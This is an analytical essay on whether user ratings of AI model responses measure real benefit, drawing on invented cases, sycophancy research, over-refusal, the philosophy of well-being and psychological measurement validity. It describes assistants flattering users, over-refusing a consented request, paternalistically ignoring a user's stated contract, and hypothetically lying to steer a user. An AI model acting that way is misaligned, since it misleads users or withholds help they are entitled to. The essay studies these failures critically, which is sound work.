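# User ratings and real benefit when the right help frustrates the user

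## Corrections, refusals and unwelcome advice that users rate badly

Some people who use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude rate the responses they receive. Developers use these ratings to train assistants and to choose between versions of them, treating a high rating as a sign that the response helped the user. That is a fair assumption for most requests, since someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can usually see at once whether it works.

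The assumption that ratings reflect benefit is weaker when the user does not want the response that would leave them better off. Benefit here means how much better off a user is with one response than with the response the assistant would otherwise have given. Frustrating help is a response that benefits the user more than the available alternative but gets a lower rating from them. In such cases, a rating or any other score is a valid measure of benefit if evidence and theory support interpreting it that way.

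### Three examples and their twins

In the first of three invented conversations, a founder who is meeting an investor tomorrow asks an assistant to tidy the financial page of her pitch. Her spreadsheet shows monthly revenue of $60,000 and costs of $45,000. The assistant tells her that she has counted $25,000 of the revenue twice, once when she sends an invoice and again when the customer pays it, so real revenue is $35,000 and the business loses $10,000 a month. She had asked for tidying, and she gives the response a thumbs-down.

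A man who suspects his partner of an affair asks how to read the messages on her phone without her finding out. The assistant declines, and offers to help him work out how to raise the suspicion with her. He rates that badly too. (The refusal also protects the partner, and how far her protection counts as a benefit to him depends on what one takes benefit to be.)

The last of the three users is an employee who has just lost a promotion to a colleague. At eleven at night, he asks for a resignation letter to send before bed. The assistant advises him to wait until morning and to find out first how long he could live without a salary. He too gives the response a thumbs-down.

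In each of these conversations, the assistant could instead have been wrong and the user right to give the same low rating. Suppose the same customers appear in two columns of the founder's spreadsheet because one column records their first subscriptions and the other their renewals, both of which are real income. The assistant wrongly concludes that the revenue was counted twice and tells her she is losing money when she is making $15,000 a month. If she believes it, she may cancel a meeting that would have gone well.

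In a matching version of the refusal case, the man's partner is in hospital with a broken wrist. She has given him her passcode and asked him to read her the messages from her employer, but he cannot find them because they are in the phone's archive. He explains this and asks where the archive is. The assistant declines because the messages belong to someone else.

The employee's twin is also angry, but he has told the assistant that he signed a contract with another firm last week, after months of thought, and that his notice must arrive before midnight for him to start on time. The assistant advises him to sleep on it, which would make him miss the deadline.

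The ratings alone don't show which three of the six thumbs-downs were objections to good help. Written comments would not settle the matter, because both founders would sincerely write that the assistant got the revenue wrong, and the one who is mistaken does not know it. More ratings of the same kind do not help either. If a thousand founders dislike hearing about a double count, their average score only measures that dislike more precisely.

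The rating doesn't include the fact that distinguishes the two cases in each pair, and where that fact can be found varies. For the employee, it is in his earlier message, which anyone can read in the transcript. For the founder, it takes someone who knows which payments are which. For the partner, the assistant has only the man's word that his partner consented, and a jealous man could tell the same story about a hospital.

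The ratings still have some value. OpenAI reasonably remarks in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong", but this can be true of all conversations together and false of corrections. Suppose an assistant makes 100 corrections, 80 right and 20 wrong, and users give a thumbs-down to 40 of the right ones and 18 of the wrong ones. The rating carries information, because wrong corrections get a thumbs-down 90% of the time and right ones only 50%. But 40 of the 58 thumbs-downs are for right corrections, so a developer who treated every thumbs-down as a sign of a fault would be mistaken more often than not. With other figures, most thumbs-downs could be for wrong corrections, and the ratings alone can't show which figures hold.

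### How developers collect and use ratings

The simplest rating is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down a user can give a conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this data from Claude. Users choose whether to rate, so rated conversations differ from the rest and may contain a disproportionate share of problems. Each rating applies to a whole conversation rather than a single response. There is also no record of how the same user would have rated a different response, which matters because judging benefit requires a comparison. A thumbs-down from the founder shows that she disliked the correction, but not what she would have thought of a tidy page with the error still in it.

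Other ratings are choices between responses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes three collections of such choices. Chatbot Arena is an open platform where real users vote between two responses, usually from different models. For HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four responses. The choice can depend on who makes it. A crowdworker playing the founder has no investor to meet and might well prefer the correction that the founder herself resents.

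Developers then train on these ratings, a method usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal scores each one, and the developer updates the model to make higher-scoring responses more likely. People cannot score every response in a sizable training run, so developers often train a second model, the preference model, on choices people have already made and use its predictions as the reward. In the usual formulation, the difference between the scores it gives two responses predicts how often people would choose one over the other.

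In this way, some people's ratings affect people who never rated anything. If raters tend to choose the response that leaves an inflated revenue figure uncorrected, the preference model will score such responses higher, and the next founder who double-counts revenue will be less likely to hear about it. But human ratings are only one of several influences. OpenAI also rewards responses for being correct, being safe and following its written rules. According to Sharma and colleagues, developers now often add artificial training data generated from written principles, though human feedback still has a central role.

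OpenAI also uses ratings to choose between finished versions of a model. Before a release, it runs an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions. It gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their side-by-side choices and their patterns of use.

### Sycophancy and over-refusal

An assistant could avoid the founder's thumbs-down by praising her pitch without questioning the figure. That would be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives one account of how training can produce it. If raters reward responses that accept a question's premise, a preference model can learn to favor agreement, and training an assistant against that model can then strengthen the tendency. Training on human ratings may not be the only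 origin. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) recounts that one group of researchers found sycophancy in models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. A later attempt on other models did not reproduce the finding.

Agreeing with a user is not in itself a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. They use a separate term, inappropriate pushback, for strongly challenging a valid claim, as happened to the founder whose figures were sound. An assistant that contradicted everyone would avoid sycophancy, but it would not have helped her.

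*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) observes that the line between sycophancy and personalization, or fitting a response to the person, can be unclear. An assistant that writes an employee's resignation letter in his furious tone may be adapting to him or giving in to him, and it is hard to tell which without knowing what he would want when calm.

The assistant in the hospital case over-refuses, which means it declines a request it should have met. *AOR-Bench* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, an ordinary programming task that a model may refuse because of the word "kill". *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) attributes over-refusal to training, because teaching a model to reject more harmful requests can also lead it to reject harmless ones that look like them. A request for help with a partner's messages resembles a request to spy, even if the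 partner has agreed to it.

Wording is therefore a poor guide to whether a refusal was right, and the safety of the request doesn't always decide it either. *Blind Refusal* (2026) argues that common tests treat a refusal as mistaken only when the request is safe, so they overlook requests to get around a rule that is unjust or that an illegitimate authority has imposed.

Neither term fits the employee who had already signed a new contract. His assistant was paternalistic and overlooked what he wrote. *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants its assistant to behave, warns against paternalism as well as sycophancy and treats excessive caution as a real drawback. It also distinguishes helpfulness from "pleasing the user". In one of its examples, a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way that the assistant thinks unwise; the assistant may voice its concern but should still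 attempt the fix as asked. By the same approach, the assistant would write the first employee's letter and advise him to wait before sending it. He might rate this response much better than the bare advice and be little worse off for it. Some low ratings of sound advice may therefore be fair criticism of how the assistant gave it.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a similar document, says that the assistant "exists to help the user, not flatter them" and bans white lies. OpenAI revised it in August 2026, and the company's *Model Release Notes* list among the changes a clearer account of how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises like the founder's. Both companies have thus asked in writing for responses that some users will rate badly.

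### Why a small share of conversations matters

Help that frustrates the user may well be rare, but flawed ratings of it still matter when two assistants are compared. Most requests are for things like a translation, a recipe or a working formula, and an assistant that aims to please would answer these much as an assistant that aims to help would. Any difference between their overall ratings therefore comes mostly from the few conversations where the right help is frustrating.

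Suppose two assistants behave identically in 99% of conversations, where 90% of their ratings are positive. In the remaining 1%, one pleases users and keeps its 90%, while the other helps them and falls to 40%. Their overall scores are 90% and 89.5%. With a hundred thousand ratings for each assistant, even this small gap would be hard to attribute to chance, and a developer who relied on ratings would release the assistant that pleases users. The entire gap comes from the conversations where ratings are least trustworthy. The same applies to training, because an update that favours higher-scoring responses depends on the differences between scores.

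In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, after the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI began to withdraw it within days because it had become noticeably more sycophantic.

Even a small share of conversations is a large number when so many people use assistants. Sharma and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in a thousand conversations with Claude carry a severe risk of distorting the user's picture of reality. At a hundred million conversations a day, that would still be about 76,000. This estimate doesn't cover frustrating help, but the same arithmetic applies to it. They also find the risk of distorted beliefs, judgements or actions highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where users are more likely to raise suspicions about a partner than questions about a formula.

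### Measures that could stand in for benefit

Nobody can observe benefit directly, because the user lives with the consequences of only one response. There are four candidates for a stand-in:

- The immediate rating is a user's score, thumbs-up or choice between responses before any consequence is known.
- The later judgement is the user's own rating or regret after consequences have appeared, for instance once the investor's accountant has been through the founder's figures.
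- A delayed outcome is something that a researcher measures after the exchange other than the user's opinion of the help, such as money lost or well-being some weeks later.
- An expert assessment is a judgement of the response by someone with relevant knowledge who is not its recipient, such as an accountant who reads both the spreadsheet and the correction.

The last three draw on information that the founder did not have, or did not use, when she pressed the thumbs-down. They still cover only part of the comparison. If an employee waits until morning and then stays in his job, neither he nor a researcher who measures how he is doing a year later learns what would have happened if he had sent the letter.

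## What it means for a response to benefit a user

Because benefit is a comparison between two responses, one can write it as a difference. For a response A and an alternative B,

benefit of A over B = expected well-being given A − expected well-being given B.

Well-being is how well the user's life goes, for the user, from then on. The formula uses an expected value because the same response can lead to different results. The founder may fix the double count or ignore the warning, and the investor may or may not spot the error. Expected well-being is the user's average well-being across these results, weighted by how likely each one is. The average covers only uncertainty about the future. Whether the $25,000 appears twice is already settled when the assistant replies, so if the founder's figures were sound, a wrong correction harms the founder even if the assistant's mistake was reasonable.

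### How the alternative changes the verdict

Some invented numbers illustrate how much depends on B. Suppose the founder's well-being over the next year is worth 60 points if she fixes the figure before the meeting and 40 if she doesn't. The blunt correction she received annoys her, which takes away 2 points, and gives a 70% chance that she fixes the figure, so her expected well-being is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 − 2 = 52. A gentler correction, which tidies the page as she asked and then points out that the $25,000 seems to appear twice, would annoy her less and be more likely to work. The assistant could also tidy the page and not mention the figure, or tidy it and praise the revenue. Praise gives the lowest expected well-being because it encourages her to build the whole pitch on a figure that won't withstand scrutiny.

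| Response | Chance that she fixes the figure | Cost in annoyance | Expected well-being | Benefit of the blunt correction over this response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 70% | 2 | 52 | n/a |
| Gentler correction | 80% | 1 | 55 | −3 |
| Silence | 0% | 0 | 40 | +12 |
| Flattery | 0% | 0 | 35 | +17 |

Compared with silence, the blunt correction is frustrating help. Compared with the gentler correction, it is just clumsy.

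Philosophers call this approach the counterfactual comparative account of harm and benefit. Carlson (2018), in *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit*, describes it as probably the most widely held account and argues that it fails. In one familiar objection, you invite a friend to a party, which she enjoys very much, but without your invitation someone else would have taken her to a concert she would have enjoyed even more. The account implies that you harmed her, which many people find plainly false. It sounds just as odd to say that an accurate correction harmed the founder because a more tactful one was available.

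Carlson's own argument uses a choice between two dartboards. A player wins $1,000 for hitting the first board, $1,200 for hitting the thin ring around it and $100 for hitting the second board. The account implies that hitting the first board harms her if she would otherwise have hit the ring, and that hitting the second benefits her if she would otherwise have missed everything. Yet she has no reason to aim for the second board instead of the first.

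A developer could make the same mistake when comparing assistants. One assistant might correct the founder bluntly when it would otherwise have corrected her gently, while another keeps quiet when it would otherwise have flattered her. If each is scored against what it would otherwise have done, the blunt assistant gets −3 and the quiet one +5, even though the founder's expected well-being is 52 with the blunt one and 40 with the quiet one. The developer can avoid this mistake by comparing both assistants with the same B. Changing B then shifts both scores by the same amount, so it can change whether a response counts as a benefit or a harm, but not which response is better.

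Carlson tentatively argues that an explicitly contrastive version of the account doesn't help much either. The philosopher Alastair Norcross holds that nothing is harmful except by contrast with some particular alternative, and Eggleston (2025), in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account against him. A developer choosing between two assistants doesn't need to settle that dispute, since the developer is already comparing two particular alternatives.

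Which alternative a response should be compared with depends on the question being asked. Thieme argues in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit* that a situation raises questions about what would be good for a person, and that only some alternatives are relevant to them. If a developer asks which version of an assistant to release, the alternative is what the other version would have written. If the founder asks whether the assistant served her well, the gentler correction is relevant because the assistant could have written it. If she asks whether to use an assistant at all, the alternative is what she would have done on her own.

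### Pleasure and actual desires

The formula doesn't specify what well-being is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains it as what is ultimately good for a person, not just good as a means to something else. The usual division of theories into three kinds comes from *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Hedonistic theories identify a person's good with happiness, desire theories with getting what they want, and objective list theories with certain things that are good for people whether or not they want them. Some philosophers find the division too coarse, and *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* proposes a more expansive one, but three kinds are enough to show where the three examples depend on a choice of theory.

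On a hedonistic theory, the founder's irritation counts against the correction, but the distress she would feel in later months if nobody corrected her counts in its favor. Her business loses $10,000 a month whether she knows it or not. She will eventually find out, and it will probably hurt more once she has made promises to an investor. The employee would enjoy a few hours of relief after sending his letter and might then face months of worry about money. For the man who suspects his partner, much depends on what the messages say. Innocent ones might calm him or lead him to look for more.

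Parfit describes a version of hedonism, Preference-Hedonism, that doesn't treat pleasure as a single sensation. It holds that one experience is better than another if the person prefers it. He repeats the example of Freud, who refused painkilling drugs near the end of his life because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric. On this version, a founder who would rather feel hurt by knowing the truth than feel comfortable without knowing it is better off knowing.

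Under any form of hedonism, an error that never affects anyone's experience harms no one. If the investor cancels, and the founder closes the business a week later for family reasons without ever learning of the double count, then hedonism implies that flattery was better for her than correction. Some people will accept that, but others will think she was worse off for having false beliefs about her own company, even if she never found out.

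Desire theories can explain this second reaction. Parfit's Success Theory counts all of a person's desires about their own life, including desires about things they never observe. If the founder strongly wants people not to deceive her, flattery is bad for her even when it deceives her completely. The same reasoning can make the refusal harder to justify as a benefit to the suspicious man. If his partner is having an affair, she is already deceiving him, and instructions for reading her messages might end the deception.

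The simplest desire theory, on which something is good for a person just when they want it, faces two further problems. First, people's desires conflict. The founder wants a tidy page and the investor's money, but she presumably also wants to be right about her own revenue. Second, Parfit argues against settling such conflicts by adding up the strengths of the desires that each response satisfies. He imagines a drug that, after one injection, makes you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful, and you have a lifetime's supply, so you can always satisfy it at once. Adding up satisfied desires implies that whoever addicted you did you a great favor. Parfit finds this implausible and prefers to count only global preferences, which are about your whole life or a part of it considered as a whole.

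The employee's wish to resign at eleven at night is a little like the morning craving. It may be his strongest desire all month, and satisfying it would add a lot to any total of satisfied desires. A global preference is about something larger, such as the kind of work he wants and how much risk he will take to get it, and it already takes moods like tonight's into account. Advice to wait serves his global preference if he would rather have a steady career than the satisfaction of one furious letter, but not if he most wants to be out of that office by any means.

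The other problem is that desires can rest on mistakes. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and would have a miserable marriage. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. Likewise, the founder wants to present $60,000 of monthly revenue only because she thinks she has it.

### Informed desires and objective lists

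Many philosophers have therefore looked to what people would want if they knew more. According to Railton (2003), in *Facts and Values*, an essay first published in 1986, a person's good consists in "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue" if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs the steps that lead to this definition. One might start with what a person would want if they had full information about the thing in question, then add knowledge of the alternatives, the ability to understand the information and reason from it, and experience of any options they couldn't judge without it. But the informed person may then be very different from the actual one. Shemmer's example is an uneducated laborer whose informed self has learned mathematics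 and discovered the joy of proving theorems. The informed self wants to spend the day on a hard problem, but we can't infer much from this about what would be good for the laborer.

Railton avoids this by asking what the informed person would want the actual person to want. For example, a fully informed founder would not want to hear about the double count, because she already knows about it, but she would want her uninformed self to hear about it before tomorrow.

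The informed employee knows how long his savings would last and how he will feel in a week about the promotion. He would probably want his actual self to wait, unless he also knows that the job will never get better. The informed version of the suspicious man knows what is in his partner's messages. He might want his actual self to find out by any available means if she is having an affair, but to leave the phone alone if she isn't. Whether refusing the man benefits him therefore depends on whether she is having an affair, which neither he nor the assistant knows.

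It isn't obvious why informed desires should have this authority. The philosopher David Enoch, whose challenge Sobel sets out, compares idealizing a person's desires with checking the batteries in a watch. The check makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If idealizing desires makes them more reliable in the same way, they must be tracking a good that doesn't depend on desire. Sobel replies that information simply gives people an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Someone testing which ice cream they like best cleans their palate between flavors, and this makes sense even if there is no correct favorite apart from what they then prefer. Sobel's reply seems right about ice cream, though it is harder to say whether it works for careers and marriages. On either view, an informed preference is better evidence of benefit than an uninformed one.

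On an objective list theory, knowledge is good for the founder whether she welcomes it or not. Parfit's examples of good things also include rational activity, developing one's abilities and moral goodness. His examples of bad things include being deceived, being manipulated and losing one's liberty or dignity. The list supports correcting the founder. For the employee, it supports both a considered decision and the freedom to make an unconsidered one. For the man, knowledge counts against the refusal and moral goodness counts in favor of it. The list doesn't weight its items, so two people could accept it and still disagree about the refusal.

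Parfit ends by suggesting that what is good for someone may be a composite, such as having knowledge and strongly wanting to have it, and that either part alone has little or no value. On this view, knowing about the double count is worth little in itself to the founder while she resents it, though the correction would still help her through its effects on the meeting and the business.

Those effects explain why the theories agree as much as they do. All of them favor correcting the founder in the original story, and most versions favor advising the employee to wait if he has no savings. Money, a solvent business and a salary help people to be happy, to get most of what they want and to have most of what anyone would list as good for them. The theories also agree that the three bad responses in the twin cases did harm. They disagree when the user never discovers the truth, and they give no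 settled answer about the man who wants to read his partner's messages. Cases like the founder's are therefore best for comparing measures of benefit, because we can decide which response was better without first settling what well-being is.

### Rosati's objection and the replies to it

In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts because they identify a person's good with what a fully informed version of that person would advise. Norlin (1995), in a review of the article, distinguishes two lines of criticism.

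The first objection is that a person's good must connect with what the person cares about, and an advisor's wishes may not. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to understand what this is like for the friends, but if she has none herself, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her who loves chocolate would like her to. The suspicious man's advisor would know how it feels to discover that a partner has been reading one's messages. If the man can't feel anything of the kind, it is hard to see why the advisor's reaction should determine what is good for him.

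Rosati's second objection is that there could be no such advisor. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of cheerful obtuseness, the advisor must fully appreciate both, but appreciating each requires being a different sort of person. Someone able to be both sorts would have no settled character on which to base a preference. Shemmer accepts this objection to the usual form of the theory. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an advisor is very hard to imagine.

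Rosati herself limits the first objection. Shemmer reports that she allows an informed self's reactions can have authority if they address the concerns that made the person want a better view of the matter. The informed founder meets this condition because she wants the same investment and differs only in knowing one more fact. Beaulieu (1997), in a thesis on these objections, replies that people's ideals about what kind of person to be already help motivate them. If the suspicious man wishes he were less jealous, advice from a less jealous self addresses something he cares about.

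An account of a person's good can also require less information. Norlin points out that both objections depend on the advisor knowing everything about the options, and suggests that Rosati might accept an account based on what the person is capable of knowing. Richard Brandt's theory, in the passage quoted by Murphy (1999), requires only that a desire survive "clear and repeated judgments about established facts". Rosati criticizes Brandt too, but his standard is far easier to apply. An employee who wants to resign would need to look at his bank balance several times and see whether he still wants to. The drawback of requiring less information is that a fact the person could never take in no longer affects what counts as good for them, even if it will ruin them.

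The most useful reply for present purposes is to estimate a person's good instead of trying to define it. In a post on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author consider AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. They argue that this kind of idealization can be a reasonably accurate way of finding out what is good for someone, without being what makes it good. An estimate doesn't have to be right in every conceivable case. It also doesn't need one advisor who has lived every life. Their example is a parliament of simulated versions of the person who vote and bargain with one another. They admit that no member could compare their own life with all the others. That would be a serious fault in a definition of benefit, but a stand-in for benefit is an estimate, and people routinely accept such faults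 in estimates.

Shemmer also worries that nothing in the theory makes the advisor kind. If a man's informed self wants leisure for himself but hard work for his actual self, we should suspect him of a perverse wish to see his actual self suffer. Requiring benevolence would make the definition of well-being circular, because benevolence means wanting the other person's well-being. Shemmer proposes instead that the advice must be something the actual person could in principle reasonably accept, if only because someone they have good reason to trust could see the justification. The founder's correction passes this test if her accountant would agree with it.

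### Requests, respect and other people

The response that gives users what they asked for may not be the one that benefits them most. A tidy page that kept the inflated revenue figure would have met the founder's request but left her 12 points worse off than the blunt correction. Her request still matters because she needs a presentable page tomorrow, and if the assistant only corrects the figure, she will have to tidy the page herself. The request is also evidence of what would help her, and how good that evidence is depends on how well users judge their own interests.

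Being treated with respect is also different from benefiting. Suppose the assistant falsely tells the employee that it cannot produce letters after ten at night. He goes to bed, changes his mind about resigning and keeps his job. He may well be better off than if he had resigned, but the assistant has still treated him badly. If it instead writes the letter because the decision is his, it treats him with respect, but he may be much worse off. On Parfit's list, being manipulated or deceived is itself bad for a person, so the lie reduces the employee's benefit even if he never discovers it. A hedonist would count the lie against his benefit only if he found out or felt its effects in some other way. Neither view equates respect with benefit, so one can object to paternalism and still admit that it sometimes does people good.

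Judging the refusal requires a third distinction, between what benefits the user and what benefits someone else. Suppose the man's partner is having an affair, and reading her messages would have spared him six months of doubt. Refusing to help may then have made him worse off. It can still have been the right response, because she keeps her claim to privacy even when she behaves badly.

Parfit gives a reason not to count her protection as part of his good merely because he wants her to be safe. He imagines meeting a stranger with what people believe is a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. Much later, without Parfit knowing, the stranger is cured. It isn't plausible that Parfit's life has gone better as a result, so not every satisfied desire benefits the person who has it. Sobel adds that a theory of well-being has to leave room for informed self-sacrifice. If everything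 people wanted were good for them, nobody could knowingly give up their own good for another person's.

The refusal might benefit the man in a narrower way. Parfit also imagines a parent in exile who wants above all to have been a successful parent. If his children's lives go badly because of his mistakes, his own life has gone worse, even though he never hears about it. Similarly, if one of the man's strongest desires is to be a trustworthy partner, reading her messages would make his life fail by his own standards, whether or not she ever knew. An objective list theorist could say something similar about moral goodness, but it isn't obvious that a man becomes morally better if he behaves well only because nobody would tell him how to misbehave.

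These arguments work for some users but not others. Parfit gives the extreme case of someone whose fully informed preference is to cause other people as much pain as he can without being caught. On the Success Theory, a life spent doing this would be best for him, and even people who reject that conclusion usually admit that wronging others sometimes benefits the wrongdoer.

The right response is therefore not always the one that benefits the user, and the two have to be measured separately. If a developer could measure benefit to users perfectly and trained an assistant on nothing else, the assistant would explain how to get into the partner's phone whenever that would benefit the man. A panel that checked only whether refusals were justified would approve of refusing him, but would not learn whether the refusal left him better off. A right refusal that leaves him worse off is not frustrating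 help as the term has been used so far, because it helps someone else. A refusal to recommend a dangerous crash diet is easier to judge, since it usually protects the person who asked.

### Frustration as a cost

A response that frustrates a user can still be good for them overall, even if frustration is itself a harm. Carlson distinguishes overall harm from pro tanto harm, meaning harm in one respect. If you save someone's life and break their leg in the process, you have harmed them in one respect and probably benefited them overall. The founder's annoyance is likewise a real harm, but it should count only once, and the 2 points in the table already account for it. A developer who includes the founder's annoyance in her expected well-being and then deducts more because she pressed the thumbs-down has counted it twice, as the founder did with her revenue.

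How much the frustration harms the user depends partly on the theory of well-being. On Preference-Hedonism, a pain is worse the more unwanted it is, so a correction the night before an important meeting may be worse for the founder than the same correction a month earlier. If only global preferences count, a moment's irritation may not harm her at all, unless she has a settled preference for assistants that do as she asks without comment.

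A correction leaves the user better off than silence if p × g is greater than f, where g is what the user gains by acting on the correction, p is the chance that they act on it, and f is the harm from the frustration. For the founder, p × g is 0.7 × 20, or 14, well above her f of 2. If the mistake had been a rounding error that no investor would mind, and fixing it were worth only 2 points, p × g would be 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, and she would be better off not hearing about it. If the employee had already sent his letter and couldn't take it back, telling him that he should have waited would have frustrated him for no gain.

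Trivial corrections can also reduce p. Someone who hears about every misplaced comma may stop reading the comments, including the one about the revenue. When a gentler correction is just as informative, the extra frustration from a blunt one brings no benefit, so all of it counts against the blunt correction.

The assistant also has to account for the chance that it is wrong about the double count. Suppose the founder whose figures are sound is as likely to believe a false correction as the first founder is to believe a true one, and that believing it would leave her 30 points worse off because she would cancel her meeting. If the assistant is 80% sure of the double count, the average benefit of the blunt correction over silence falls from 12 points to 0.7 × (0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30) − 2 = 5. At 60% it is −2, and the assistant has to be about 66% sure to break even. Asking her to check whether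 the $25,000 appears twice is better, because if the assistant is wrong, she would lose a few minutes but keep the meeting.

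## What would make a measure of benefit valid

The well-being scores in the founder's example are invented. To get real ones, a developer would need a measure of benefit and some reason to trust it.

### Defining "helpful" as whatever the test records

The quickest solution is to define a helpful response as one that users rate highly. This way of thinking is known as operationalism, and the physicist Percy Bridgman gave its classic statement in 1927. His experiments reached pressures at which every existing gauge failed, so he had to devise new ones and had reason to ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) quotes his answer: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". By this definition, length measured with a ruler and length measured by timing a beam of light are, strictly speaking,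 two concepts. Some psychologists adopted the idea, including Edward Tolman, who treated hunger in rats as the time since they last ate.

If "helpful" means "gets a thumbs-up", the correction the founder received was unhelpful, and so was the false one her twin received. Ratings are then automatically a valid measure of helpfulness, because they define it. But the founder is still losing $10,000 a month, and it still matters whether the correction left her better off, even if the developer has to ask that in different words. A developer who defines helpfulness by ratings and then claims that a more helpful assistant improves people's lives needs separate evidence for that claim.

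The definition also makes some ordinary remarks nonsensical. Six months later, the founder might say that the correction she disliked was the most helpful thing anyone told her that year. Under the definition, she would be contradicting herself. And if every procedure has its own concept, her thumbs-down and her later opinion can't disagree, because they are about different things.

Bridgman let scientists keep one name for several procedures if their results agreed wherever more than one could be used, and he later admitted that his slogan went too far when taken out of context. When help frustrates the user, immediate ratings and later consequences disagree, so even Bridgman's own rule doesn't allow a developer to call both of them "helpfulness". Later psychologists kept a modest version of operationalism, in which an operational definition is a provisional note of what a researcher is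 counting. A developer can count thumbs-ups and report them under that name.

### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the same problem with tests of anxiety and intelligence. They had usually validated a test by correlating its scores with a criterion, a result the tester cared about. For example, a test of how well applicants manipulate wooden blocks is useful to an employer if it predicts how well they will work. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, considered what to do when no available criterion fully captures the quality being measured. Checking each criterion against a better one would never end, so they proposed spelling out what a theory implies about the quality, which they called a construct, and checking whether the scores behave as the theory predicts.

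In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, scores on a test correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough for a researcher who only wants to predict sweating. But if the researcher claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, people with high scores should also seem tense to their friends, and patients with an anxiety disorder should score higher than other people. If it measures ambition, scores should be related to career goals. Cronbach and Meehl call the set of laws that connects a construct to other constructs and to observations a nomological network.

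The founder's case already supplies a small network of this kind. The benefit of correcting her should depend on whether the error is real, shrink as the error gets smaller, and not fall when the assistant makes the same point more gently, provided she is as likely to act on it. A researcher could test any candidate measure by changing one of these things at a time. Immediate ratings would probably pass the test of tone, but they fail the test of whether the error is real, because both founders in the twin cases press the thumbs-down.

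A failed prediction doesn't always count against the measure. Suppose employees' ratings of advice to wait are unrelated to how they are doing a month later. The ratings may be a poor measure of benefit, but waiting may also matter less than the theory assumed, or a month may be too short to tell. Cronbach and Meehl say a researcher may revise the theory after such a result but must then test the revision on new data. They also warn against asking whether a test is valid in general: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". A thumbs-up may therefore be good evidence that a spreadsheet formula works but poor evidence that a correction was needed.

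A measure can also become more trustworthy than the criterion that first supported it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust mercury thermometers partly because the readings agreed with touch. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, since different observers read them alike and samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists eventually explained why heat makes mercury expand, and nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. Intelligence tests likewise first gained support by agreeing with teachers' opinions of their pupils. A measure of benefit could begin with cases like the founder's, where hardly anyone doubts which response was better, and then earn some trust in harder cases. It would have to do this without a theory as firm as the physics of heat to support it.

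### Agreement between methods

Different measures of the same thing should agree. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) call this convergent evidence, and require the agreement to come from independent methods. If a founder presses thumbs-down and then gives one star out of five, the two ratings agree but are not independent, because both record her own opinion. Campbell and Fiske also require discriminant evidence, which means that a measure should not correlate too strongly with measures of something else.

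Their reason is that every score reflects the method as well as the quality it is supposed to measure. To separate the two, a researcher measures several qualities by several methods and compares the correlations. Campbell and Fiske reanalyze a study that measured schoolchildren's courtesy and honesty by classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated 0.74 with each other, but their correlation with the test was only 0.13 for courtesy and 0.12 for honesty. The weak agreement between the methods could be the fault of either or both, since the test wasn't very consistent even with itself.

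Ratings are especially prone to halo effects, in which a general impression of someone affects every judgement about them. Campbell and Fiske mention an early finding that ratings of teachers' intelligence correlated 0.63 with ratings of their voice quality. The psychologist who reported this correlation thought it was unreasonably high.

The same design would suit an assistant. Users could rate each response for accuracy and warmth, while an accountant checked the accuracy and a linguist coded the warmth. If users' accuracy ratings followed their own warmth ratings more closely than the accountant's findings, they would mostly be using "accurate" to mean "pleasant". Cronbach and Meehl show how to quantify this contamination. If a test correlates 0.40 with something irrelevant to the construct, at least 0.40 squared, or 16%, of its reliable variation is irrelevant. So if ratings correlated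 0.5 with warmth among responses of equal benefit, at least a quarter of their reliable variation would be unrelated to benefit, and the other three quarters might be too.

Agreement between methods also means little unless there is some reason to think they measure the same thing. *Operationism again*, a reply in a debate about Bridgman, gives the example of a thermometer in the mouth and a tape measure around the belly that both read 37.

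### Causes and consequences

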